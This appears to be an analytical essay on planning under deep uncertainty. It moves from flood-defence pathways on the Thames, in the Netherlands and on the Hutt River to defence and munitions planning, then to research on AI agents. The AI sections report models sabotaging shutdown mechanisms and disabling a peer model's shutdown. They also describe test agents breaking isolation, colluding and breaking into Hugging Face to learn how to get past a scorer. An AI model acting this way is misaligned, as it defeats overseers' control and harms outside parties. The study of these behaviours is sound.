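The flood planners used dynamic adaptive policy pathways, or adaptive pathways for short. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Andrew Warren and Jan Kwakkel explain the method in the handbook edited by Marchau and colleagues. It grew out of the Dutch government's wish for plans that would not go out of date with each new forecast. When new national climate scenarios came out in 2006, officials had to change regulations and update every strategic plan that relied on the old ones.

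Haasnoot and her colleagues start by asking how much change a measure can take before it stops meeting its objective, whereas planners usually start from a forecast and ask what will have happened by a given year. They call this limit the adaptation tipping point, and they use scenarios only afterwards, to estimate when it might be reached. A new forecast therefore changes the estimated date but not the tipping point.

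The work has seven steps:

1. Describe the system, set objectives that someone can measure, and list the main uncertainties.
2. Find the conditions under which the present arrangements stop meeting the objectives.
3. List possible measures, find the tipping point of each in the same way, and drop the ineffective ones.
4. Draw a map of the sequences in which one measure can follow another, and compare their costs and side effects.
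5. Choose the first steps and the long-term options, decide what to do now to keep those options available, and fix the signposts to watch and the trigger values that call for the next step.
6. Carry out the first steps.
7. Monitor the signposts. When one reaches its trigger, start the next measure or reconsider the plan.

Suppose the coastal town has three measures available to keep the sea out. The heights are invented, and the sea rises by either 1 cm or 0.5 cm a year.

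| Measure | Works up to a rise of | Year it fails, fast rise | Year it fails, slow rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small wall | 50 cm | 50 | 100 |
| Raised wall | 100 cm | 100 | 200 |
| Harbour barrier | 150 cm | 150 | 300 |

Planners often draw such a table like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and the stations are where the town can switch to another line. The town can move from the small wall to the raised wall and later to the barrier, or go straight to the barrier and save the cost of raising the wall. If it sells the land at the harbour mouth, the barrier line disappears from the map. Residents may disagree about the best route, since people who fish from the harbour might prefer any wall to a barrier.

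The trigger has to come before the tipping point because building takes time. If raising the wall takes 15 years and the sea is rising fast, the town must start at 35 cm. If the sea is rising slowly, it reaches 35 cm in year 70, and the town finishes 15 years early. The best trigger for a slow rise is 42.5 cm, but with a fast rise that would leave the town exposed for seven and a half years. Underestimating the building time can do as much harm. If the work takes 25 years instead of 15 and the town starts at 35 cm, a fast rise leaves it exposed for ten years.

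Haasnoot and her colleagues want signals to be timely, so that the next measure is working before it is needed, and reliable, with no missed signals or false alarms. They warn against the indicators officials would naturally choose, such as whether defences still meet the legal standard, because these often depend on rare extremes. The chance of seeing at least one hundred-year storm in 20 years is 18%. If such storms become twice as common, the chance rises to only 33%, so planners would probably still see none. Average sea level, by contrast, changes steadily enough to reveal a trend.

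### The Thames Estuary

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, has operated since 1982. It works with about 330 km of walls and embankments and eight other major barriers and gates. In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, published a plan for this system up to 2100. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes the plan as a set of possible pathways with a framework for switching between them.

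Downstream of the Thames Barrier, the walls have to hold back ordinary high tides and storm tides. Upstream they are lower, because the Environment Agency closes the barrier when a tide would overtop them. As the sea rises, more ordinary tides will be high enough to do so, and the Agency will have to close the barrier more often. According to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, frequent closures harm water quality and shipping, and leave too little time for maintenance, which makes the barrier less reliable. The barrier can therefore reach its tipping point through overuse as well as through higher storm tides. Raising the upstream walls lets the Agency leave the gates open more often.

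The Environment Agency completed its first full update of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2023. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists two changes of date.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls for the first time | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the long-term replacement or upgrade for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls for the first time | 2065 | 2050 |
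| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The first downstream raising will be 30 to 60 cm, depending on the place, and the second, due by 2070, will be 100 to 150 cm. Some upstream walls will need to be raised by about 50 cm by 2050 and by another 50 cm by 2090. The Agency says these heights will stay the same even if the deadlines move, as one would expect from Haasnoot's method.

The Agency has seven options for the barrier. It could upgrade the present one, either alone or with four areas of marsh set aside to store flood water. It could build a new barrier downstream, in Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The other three add a second set of gates and locks for ships, either to the present barrier or to a new one in either reach, so that the gates could close on many ordinary tides. The Agency judges these three too expensive for the sea-level rise it now projects, but expects to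 need one of them by 2120 whatever it builds first.

In 2012 it favoured two of the seven options, upgrading the present barrier and building a new one in Long Reach. When it reviewed the economic case, the options had become more similar in their costs and benefits, so it decided to keep all of them open until 2040.

### What the Agency built and what it put off

Most of the work so far has been repair. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme* describes the first ten years of construction, which ended in March 2025. The Agency and its contractors inspected the whole system, then refurbished or replaced the parts in the worst condition, at a total value of over £450 million. They repaired brickwork at Deptford, rebuilt sea defences on Canvey Island and replaced worn tracks in the barrier's latching mechanism.

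The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the plan will cost about £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, so the first decade's programme was worth about 3% of what is still to come. The estimate has risen by around half since 2012, which the Agency attributes to inflation, defences wearing out faster than expected, and a better understanding of the existing system. Government grants will not cover the full cost, so the Agency has to find contributions from the businesses and landowners who benefit.

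The Environment Agency has not yet secured the land for a new barrier. It has marked out areas of interest of 4 square kilometres in Long Reach and 7 in Gravesend Reach, and will narrow them down later. Until it chooses one of the seven options, it needs rights to land for all of them, which makes the task larger. The Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* sets a deadline of 2030 for a plan of how, when and where to secure the land. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, so a few planning permissions in the wrong places could remove an option before anyone has decided to drop it.

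The Agency has some legal powers that help it maintain the walls, but they don't give it a site for a barrier. It can repair a riverside defence that is in very poor condition and may charge the owner. In an area covered by an Act of 1879, it can carry out works on flood defences and recover the cost.

### Whether a trigger changed the Thames plan

Monitoring led the Agency to bring forward the date for raising the upstream walls. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the ten-year review found sea levels rising at about the rate the original plan had assumed, so there was no reason to change the 2070 date. But the Agency was closing the barrier more often as the sea rose, which suggested raising the walls before 2065.

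This was looser than a trigger in Haasnoot's sense. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a fixed cycle, with indicators checked every five years and the plan updated every ten. The indicators include the population, the condition of the defences and the rate of sea-level rise. Officials weighed them together at a scheduled review and moved a deadline, but did not switch pathways. Work on raising the upstream walls has yet to start.

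The Agency also moved the choice of a long-term option from 2050 to 2040, mainly to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction rather than because of the sea. The 2012 plan allowed 20 years between the choice and a working barrier, and the new one allows 30. The Agency had made the same mistake about building time as the town, but discovered it early enough to correct it.

The number of barrier closures is also an awkward indicator. Of a little over 221 closures since 1982, 50 came in 2013–14, so one wet winter can look like a trend. The number depends partly on the Agency's choices too. It sometimes closes the gates as a precaution because tidal forecasts are imprecise, and it closes them during river floods to keep the tide out while the river drains. It intends to improve the forecasts by 2030 and to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods from 2035. Both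 changes will reduce closures even if the sea keeps rising as before.

The 2070 deadline may have to move earlier. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, cites a 2026 *Financial Times* report in which senior Agency officials said the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because heavier use has worn it faster than expected. They put the cost at £20 billion or more, compared with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion. This account is second-hand, the officials are unnamed, and the Agency's published deadline is still 2070. If the officials are right, the barrier alone would cost more than the Agency's estimate for the entire estuary.

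The report also says that construction could take up to 30 years. If it takes that long, work must start in 2040, the year the Agency has set for choosing a barrier, for the barrier to be ready by 2070. Work would have to start in 2030 for a barrier to be ready by 2060, and should have started in 2020 for one to be ready by 2050. The Agency's review cycle is slower than these earlier dates would require. In August 2026 it added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)*, its online collection of documents about the plan, and it intends to begin the next full update by 2030.

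### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Delta Programme is the Dutch national plan for flood safety and fresh water. Its staff adopted the pathways method and helped develop it. Wim Kuijken, who headed the programme, said in 2010 that it aimed to keep as many options open as possible and to avoid "lock-in", meaning commitments that are very hard to get out of.

Its treatment of the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, is an example. A dam separates the lake from the sea, and surplus water drains out at low tide, which gets harder as the sea rises. In 2008 a government committee recommended letting the lake rise by up to 1.5 metres over the century so that it could still drain by gravity, which would have required higher dykes and new harbours all around the shore. In 2014 the government decided to hold the lake's winter level roughly where it was until 2050 and to add pumps to the dam. A smaller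 rise after 2050 remains possible. Pumps cost money to run, but a later government can add more of them or switch them off.

While treating the lake cautiously and reversibly, the Dutch are also running one of the largest flood-defence programmes in the world. Since 2017, Dutch law has set a target that by 2050 nobody living behind a dyke should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. Meeting it means strengthening many hundreds of kilometres of dyke, and a dedicated fund provides more than a billion euros a year for this and the programme's other work. The fixed target gives the dyke programme a stopping point, because a dyke that meets the standard needs no more height until conditions change.

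The Dutch also tried to keep later governments from abandoning their adaptive plan. A law that took effect in 2012 created the post of Delta Commissioner, guaranteed the fund, and required a new programme to go to parliament each year. The programme's staff review its main decisions every six years. The first review, in 2020, left them largely in place, and the second is due in 2026.

Around 2017 and 2018, research on Antarctic ice suggested that the sea could rise much faster after 2050 than the programme had assumed. The government responded in 2019 with a research programme on sea-level rise to study how long the present strategies would last and what could follow them. Haasnoot and her colleagues count more research among the proper responses to a signal. It is also the cheapest response, and an agency can always choose it to avoid a hard decision.

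### The Hutt River

The Hutt River runs through Lower Hutt, a city beside Wellington, New Zealand. In its 2001 flood plan, the regional council aimed to contain a flow of 2,300 cubic metres a second, which engineers then expected about once in 440 years. Climate change will make flows that size more frequent, so an embankment of the same height will give less protection each decade.

The council's staff worked with Haasnoot and Judy Lawrence, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and used a simulation game to introduce the idea of pathways. Players manage an imaginary river over a simulated century without knowing its future climate, and see how early choices restrict later ones. The planners then compared several ways of widening the real river's corridor, which differed in how much room they gave the water and how many properties the council would have to buy.

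The New Zealand planners did not have exact tipping points for everything they cared about. Haasnoot and her colleagues cite this work as an example of how people can often rank measures by how much change each will cope with, even when they can't put a number on any of them. Such a ranking is enough to draw a map, but not to work out when to move from one line to the next, so the council still needed to decide what to monitor.

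The council has since bought many homes and businesses beside the river to make room for a wider channel, as part of a project that also includes a new road interchange and changes to the city centre. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of planners acquiring land before they needed all of it. It also most obviously burdened other people, since households in the river corridor have to move so that the council can keep its options open.

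### From named enemies to capabilities

Military planners face a different kind of uncertainty, because the enemy chooses what to do. In the 1990s the Pentagon sized American forces to fight two major wars at nearly the same time. Analysts tested those forces mainly against an Iraqi attack in the Gulf and a North Korean attack on South Korea, using standard assumptions about the size of the enemy force, the warning time and the help from allies.

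Paul Davis, a senior analyst at RAND, had argued since the early 1990s that the standard assumptions hid most of the uncertainty. A force that could defeat an Iraqi attack after ten days' warning, with Saudi airfields open to American aircraft, might lose if it had only two days' warning and the airfields were under missile fire. In his view, naming the enemy removes only a small part of the uncertainty, and planners ought to test forces across the whole range of circumstances. *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (Davis, 2012), a technical report for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, reviews this research.

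The Quadrennial Defense Review, a strategy document that the Pentagon then sent to Congress every four years, adopted a similar idea in September 2001. Its "capabilities-based" approach put more weight on how an opponent might fight than on who the opponent would be or where the war would take place. Planners using it list what the forces should be able to do, such as hitting moving targets at long range or protecting airfields from missiles. They then test these abilities in many different circumstances, find the shortfalls, and choose which to fix.

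The obvious criticism is that such a plan sets no upper limit on forces. A planner preparing to fight Iraq can stop once the forces are strong enough to beat it, but one preparing for any opponent can always imagine a stronger one, or a war with less warning, and so find a reason to buy more. Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its paperclips has the same problem.

In 2002, Davis defined capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within an economic framework that forces planners to choose. The budget fixes total spending, and the analysis helps planners divide it. A planner who wants better missile defence has to say what the services should give up for it.

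The reply is right about how the method works, but Congress sets the budget ceiling for its own reasons, and the services can use a list of uncovered dangers to ask for more money. The 2001 review did set a different kind of limit by requiring forces to be able to defend the United States, deter attacks in four regions, defeat aggression in two overlapping wars, and win one of them decisively. Planners can meet this requirement, which resembles the two-war standard it replaced more than the word "capabilities" suggests.

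### Choosing a stock of munitions

Guided weapons are a good test of the approach, because armed forces buy them years in advance and need very different quantities in different wars. Loeb (2005), in a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, criticised the Pentagon for predicting demand from a few specific scenarios and not making cost an integral part of the calculation. This made it hard for planners to see what they would lose in one kind of war by preparing for another. He used robust planning to build a capabilities-based alternative.

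Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied robust decision making to the mix of air-delivered weapons. RAND calls the study a proof-of-concept demonstration and concludes that the method could help defence planners make plans that hold up in futures they can't predict. The study is evidence that analysts can apply the method to munitions, but it provides little information about what the services later bought.

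An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a bomb costs 1 and a long-range missile costs 4. Bombs work only against an enemy with weak air defences, while missiles work against any enemy. Each war has 60 targets, each target needs one weapon, and the budget is 120.

| Stock | Cost | Targets hit, weak defences | Targets hit, strong defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bombs | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 bombs and 20 missiles | 120 | 60 | 20 |
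| 30 missiles | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 missiles | 240 | 60 | 60 |

A planner who expects weak defences buys the bombs and saves half the money. A planner who uses maximin within the budget chooses 30 missiles, because the worst result is then 30 targets instead of 20. A planner who uses minimax regret compares each option with the best that the budget allows in each war. That planner chooses the mixed stock, whose largest regret is 10, because the missiles have a regret of 30 if the defences turn out to be weak. As with the town's sea walls, the choice depends as much on the decision rule as on the facts.

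Without the budget, a planner who wants to hit every target in both wars buys 60 missiles at twice the price. If a third war is added, with 120 targets behind strong defences, the planner needs 120 missiles, costing 480. Adding a scenario can raise this requirement but never lower it. A budget of 120 keeps spending at 120 however many wars the analysts add, but it leaves at least half the targets standing in the harder wars. A general could reasonably cite this as a reason to raise the budget.

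### Whether water and defence planners hedged differently

The flood cases only partly support the idea that water planners take small steps and reserve rights, in contrast to defence planners who build broad capacity that alarms their rivals. The Thames agency has taken small steps so far, but it has identified land without securing it. The Dutch postponed a large change to the IJsselmeer and still spend heavily on dykes. The New Zealand council did acquire land early. The later steps on the Thames are enormous, and the small first steps make sense only because somebody is expected to carry out the later ones.

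The claim that robust planning led the Pentagon to buy more weapons, or more threatening ones, is harder to support. American forces already had broad capacity in the 1990s, when the Pentagon planned against named enemies, so capabilities-based planning cannot explain that capacity. The munitions study demonstrates a method, but supporting the claim would require a record of purchases that resulted from robust planning.

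One of the 2001 review's four main goals was to dissuade other countries from future military competition with the United States, a goal that rivals could fairly regard as a threat. In Assumption-Based Planning this is a shaping action, because it means holding so large a lead that others give up trying to catch up. A planner who knew who the rival would be could still want that lead, but uncertainty makes it more attractive because a lead over everyone works against any rival.

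A rival who sees a growing stock of long-range missiles may strengthen its air defences or buy missiles too, whereas the sea doesn't respond to a higher wall. In the example, if the rival adds 20 targets, a planner who wants to hit them all needs 20 more missiles. The rival also can't tell whether the stock is for defence, because missiles that can get through air defences in a long war could also be used to start one. As with the water company's cash reserve, the owner's intent is what matters.

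Flood planners also limit other people's options, though the people affected are their own citizens. The Thames plan divides the estuary into 23 areas, each with its own policy. In the marshes of the outer estuary, the Agency will mostly keep defences at their present height and accept more flooding as the sea rises, because major works there would protect very few properties. After 2035, the barrier will stop protecting parts of west London from smaller river floods, so that its gates last longer for everyone else, but the Agency has promised to arrange other protection there first. Riverside owners will have to raise their walls by a date the Agency set. By the four tests suggested for the water company's hedges, these measures reduce some people's options, and a flooded marsh is hard to restore. They differ from a seizure of the river because a government answerable to those people can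 change the policy.

### How little a quiet decade proves

Nobody knows yet whether adaptive plans work better than conventional ones. The Thames plan cannot be compared with a conventional plan for the same river, and the places that adopted the method are mostly rich, with competent water authorities that might have done well with any method. An agency with a conventional plan would probably also have noticed that it was closing its barrier more often.

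The absence of floods is very weak evidence of whether a city's defences are good or mediocre. If the defences can withstand anything short of a thousand-year flood, the chance that a flood overwhelmed them in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 is about 1.4%. If they fail in a five-hundred-year flood, the chance is 2.8%. The city would almost certainly have stayed dry in either case.

It is hard to judge even whether delay saves money. At a discount rate of 3%, putting off a barrier for 23 years halves its cost in today's terms. If the barrier's cost after inflation rose from £8 billion to £20 billion during the delay, waiting lost money, because half of £20 billion is more than £8 billion. But if the early estimate was too low and the barrier would have cost £20 billion at the start, waiting saved half of that. The rise in the published estimates for the Thames Barrier is consistent with either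 explanation.

Much of the evidence also comes from the agencies themselves. The Environment Agency reports that its first ten-year programme met all its objectives and saved £110 million through efficiencies, but the claim comes with no outside evaluation. The agency's admissions of problems are easier to believe. It has said that its costs rose by half, that defences are wearing out faster than expected, that it has a funding gap, and that it needed ten more years than it had allowed between choosing a barrier and using it.

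Planners designed the Thames plan around uncertainty about sea level, but the sea has risen at about the rate they expected. The surprises came from worn-out walls, heavier use of the gates, prices and slow planning procedures. Regular reviews caught several of these problems, although nobody had drawn a pathway for them.

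## Tests of AI systems that choose under uncertainty

Researchers can run the same AI system thousands of times and change one condition at a time, which they cannot do with a decade of planning on the Thames. Some have trained agents with a robust decision rule. Others have offered language models bets with unknown odds, or watched what models do when a shutdown threatens their task. Very few have varied how much a system knows while keeping its goal fixed, so most results are only indirect evidence of whether uncertainty leads an agent to seek power.

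### Choosing where an agent trains

Developers who train an agent by rewarding it have to decide which environments it practises in. A robot that must find its way around any building could practise on countless floor plans, and nobody knows which ones it will meet. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, treated this as a decision without odds and matched three training methods to the classical rules:

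- Drawing floor plans at random treats them all as equally likely, as Laplace's rule does. The usual name for this is domain randomisation.
- Letting an adversary build the plans on which the agent scores lowest corresponds to maximin.
- Letting an adversary build the plans on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score corresponds to minimax regret.

In their maze example, random placement of obstacles rarely produces anything like a maze, so the agent learns little about mazes. The maximin adversary instead makes the mazes too hard. The surest way for it to keep the agent's score low is to wall off the goal, and the agent cannot learn from an unsolvable maze.

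Measuring regret requires knowing the best possible score, which Dennis and colleagues estimate by training a second agent. One round of their method goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds an environment.
2. The agent in training and the second agent each try it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score.
4. The adversary and the second agent receive rewards for raising this number, and the first agent for lowering it.

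If the second agent's best score is 0.9 and the first agent averages 0.3, the adversary scores 0.6. If the adversary walls off the goal, all three score zero. The adversary therefore scores above zero only on mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, so it has to build harder mazes as the first agent improves. Agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar test environments than agents trained by the other two methods.

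Dennis and colleagues also proved that if success and failure are clearly separated, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret will choose such a policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the guarantee and its main condition, that training reaches an equilibrium where neither the agent nor the adversary could gain by changing only its own behaviour. A real training run may stop well short of this equilibrium.

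### Mice that collect too many keys

An agent can be competent and still pursue the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese.

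Suppose the cheese is in the corner in all but one of 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 of the average reward, so ordinary training, which never finds exactly the best policy, may produce that behavior. An adversary that selects mazes with high regret would instead present the unusual ones repeatedly, because the mouse may lose nearly all the reward there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's largest regret is within some small amount of the minimum, its average reward is within that amount of the best policy's under any mix of mazes. The proof assumes that the developers can generate the unusual mazes and that the reward is correct in them.

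Agents then trained in three simple games, with the share of unusual levels varying from 0.001% to 10%. With domain randomisation, the mouse still went for the corner until about 10% of the mazes were unusual. All the regret-based methods avoided this when the share was 1%. The strongest one, which edits old levels to make new ones and calculates the best possible score exactly, worked at every positive share tested in all three games. Developers of complicated systems usually can't calculate that score.

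The third game comes closest to a test of resource-gathering. The mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key nearly always makes sense. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The key-collecting system that Thorstad described played an earlier version of this game, and *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that the system took every key when only half of them were useful.

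Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded how many keys the mice carried, and found that the mice that scored badly were still capable but kept collecting keys. With domain randomisation, this lasted until unusual levels made up about 10% of training. Regret-based training that used the exact best possible score corrected it whenever training included any share of unusual levels. But when the researchers estimated the best possible score from the highest one a mouse had ever achieved, the level-editing method did worse than domain randomisation. A mouse rarely opens all three chests by luck, so the estimate was too low. This made the calculated regret too small, and the adversary neglected the levels that would have corrected the mouse.

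On this evidence, training with a robust rule can reduce unnecessary gathering if it measures regret well, and can increase it if it does not. These games can't show whether a robust rule makes an agent hedge, because the mouse sees the whole maze at every step, including all the keys and chests, so a spare key doesn't protect it against anything. It was the developers who faced uncertainty, because they did not know which levels the mouse would meet. The researchers also did not measure how many options the mice kept open.

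The theory also covers agents that see only part of their level, where hedging could be useful, but its guarantee is weaker for them. If two levels look alike but need different responses, no policy can be best in both, so some regret is unavoidable. An agent that has reached this minimum has no further incentive to improve in other levels, even where it could reduce its regret.

### Language models and unknown odds

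Ellsberg's urn problem is easy to give to a language model because it fits in a paragraph. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unspecified mixture. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time. People are much less consistent. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 experiments on Ellsberg's bets, in which a median of 59% of people avoided the unknown odds.

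Always choosing the known urn when both urns offer the same prize does not show that a model would pay much to avoid ambiguity. Someone who thinks red and black equally likely is indifferent between the urns and loses nothing by always taking the known one. A better measure would be how large the unknown urn's prize must be before the model switches. Suppose the known urn pays 100, so a bet on it is worth 50 on average. If an agent judges by the worst odds and thinks the chance of winning from the unknown urn lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it will switch when that urn pays more than 125. If it considers every mixture possible, it will never switch. In both cases, it would take the known urn every time at equal prizes.

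The models may also be repeating what they have read, because textbooks discuss Ellsberg's problem at length and report that people prefer the urn whose mix of colours is known. Testing them on bets with the same structure but different wording, such as bets on rainfall or delivery times, would help show whether they tend to choose this way or are recalling the textbook result.

The choices are not entirely stable. When the researchers tried to steer the models towards sadness, one of their two techniques moved two small models, Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, closer to indifference. An agent whose aversion to ambiguity weakens under such steering is unlikely to have a settled policy of hedging, though results from small models may not apply to the most capable ones.

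Other work tests models' choices when the odds are known. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gave models tasks such as steering a drone and allocating care to patients. It held the probabilities constant, as behavioural economists do to isolate a person's attitude to risk. This is a sound way to study risk, but it removes ambiguity, so a model that took few chances in such a test might still behave quite differently when the odds are unknown.

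Researchers have paid much less attention to insurance and reserves, although these are closer to what a planner buys. The nearest test is *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), in which models manage a simulated company's finances over a long period and can raise funds. Human experts who ran the same company with the same tools allocated its resources far better. They reconciled the accounts regularly and acted decisively when conditions were good. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and a version of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters did 4.9 times as well as one with 397 billion.

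The experiment measured how well the models managed under uncertainty, but it did not compare a company that knew its prospects with one that did not. A model that raises too much money may be hedging or may just be bad at finance, and one that holds no reserves may simply not have thought ahead. Models that plan this poorly are weak evidence for or against the idea that uncertainty leads capable agents to accumulate resources.

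### Tests of shutdown and survival

Shutdown is the classic example of an obstacle to almost any goal. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The group gave thirteen language models a simple task in an environment where a shutdown mechanism might stop them before they finished. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to complete the task. Models differed greatly in how often they did this.

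The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's earlier account, some prompts ask the model to allow the shutdown, others tell it that it must, and the firmest add that this instruction takes priority over all others. Firmer wording generally reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Grok 4 resisted more under the stricter wording, with its rate rising from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Models were also consistently less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

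Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines one of these cases, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. The researchers concluded from the model's written reasoning that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated clearly that complying with the shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting.

This experiment comes closer than the other shutdown tests to varying uncertainty, because vague instructions leave it unclear which outcome the user values more, and the definition of deep uncertainty includes disputed or unknown values. However, the clearer prompt both removed that doubt and gave priority to the shutdown. A prompt that gave priority to the task just as clearly would remove the same doubt but would presumably produce more resistance. The experiment therefore shows that the model's priorities affected its behavior, but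 not that its uncertainty did.

It also leaves open how to classify the behaviour. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts, since the theory never required a separate wish to survive. That seems right about the theory, but it matters in practice whether a developer can stop the behaviour with one sentence, which worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for Grok 4.

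Later studies also differ on how much the prompt matters. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once they removed language that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language when they tested whether models would protect other models. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a history of friendly interaction with. Protecting another model doesn't obviously serve the first model's own task, so this behavior may come more from patterns learned from human writing than from reasoning about how to complete the task.

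In another kind of test, one model judges what another writes. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used this method on versions of OLMo-3, an open model, saved at different stages of training. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. The judge scores each response from 0 to 1 for signs of unrequested intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. In one prompt, the model is helping to organise a climate conference and has to say how it would handle a situation. Comparing versions of one model is a good way to find out what training adds. But the score depends on how the judge interprets the text, and a model that describes a plan might not carry it out.

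*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested agents run by eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a simulated grid with scattered sources of energy, without instructing them to survive. Staying still uses one unit of energy per step, moving uses two, and reproducing takes 150. An agent that runs out of energy dies. An agent with 20 units can therefore wait for 20 steps or spend 10 steps searching for more.

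Each agent sees only two cells in every direction, so it has a reason to save energy that an agent with a map would not have. A second run with the whole grid visible would have shown how much of the saving came from uncertainty, but the range of vision is fixed in the design.

*Survival Games* (2025) put one robot, controlled by a language model, with two simulated people who followed fixed rules. Food was scarce, everyone began with the same amount, and the simulation ran for about six days. The researchers looked for theft, deception and neglect, and varied the moral guidance in the robot's prompt. They ran each combination of model and prompt three times, which is too few to reliably detect uncommon behaviour. If a robot steals in one run out of five, there is a 51% chance that three runs will include no theft.

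These studies can show that some models resist shutdown or compete for scarce goods under certain conditions. They do not test the argument about robust planning, because none of them varied how much information the models had about the world and compared the results. Scarcity also gives even a perfectly informed agent a reason to take food from others.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The strongest case of agents seeking access because they lacked information happened by accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, draws on about 1,300 transcripts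 and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a target program using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, as the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw.

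The agents had already found a shortcut to the correct answers, but their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. After reading a paper about the test, they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained any other way. They hoped private data at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, and METR judged that this was their main motive, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

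If the agents had known how they would be scored, they would have had little reason to attack another company. In this sense, their ignorance led them to seek access to systems they had no right to enter. The access was a way to learn, like a pilot plant that a company builds before deciding whether to build a full-scale one. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task.

However, uncertainty alone does not explain what the agents did. Information is worth seeking only if it could change a choice, and an agent with an impossible task had nothing to lose by submitting the answer it had. The details of the scoring were very useful only to an agent prepared to deceive the scorer. Even if the check had existed and the agents had known exactly how it worked, they would still have had a reason to tamper with it. Better information might then have made their attack on the scoring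 system more precise instead of preventing it.

Their state of mind was also less like deep uncertainty than it first appears, because they held a fairly definite but false belief about the scorer and were unsure mainly about the details. METR reports nothing to suggest that they were weighing worst cases or regrets.

Impossible tasks are a strong rival explanation. METR says these tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and that the agents that began the search leading them to one another usually had impossible tasks. The agents also influenced each other. Of 533 that had been using the shared channel for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to cooperate with other agents in some situations.

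The evidence has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and these made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR's judgement about motive rests largely on the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence than their actions alone but may be incomplete. The most important limit is the lack of a comparison group, because OpenAI did not give the same tasks to other agents that knew how the scoring worked.

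### The missing experiment

An experiment could test the argument by keeping the agent and its goal the same and changing only what the agent knows. The game of keys and chests could be adapted for this. Suppose a mouse must gather all its keys before entering a corridor that is equally likely to contain one chest or five. Each chest is worth 1, and the time spent gathering each key subtracts 0.3. These numbers are invented.

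| Keys gathered | One chest | Five chests | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
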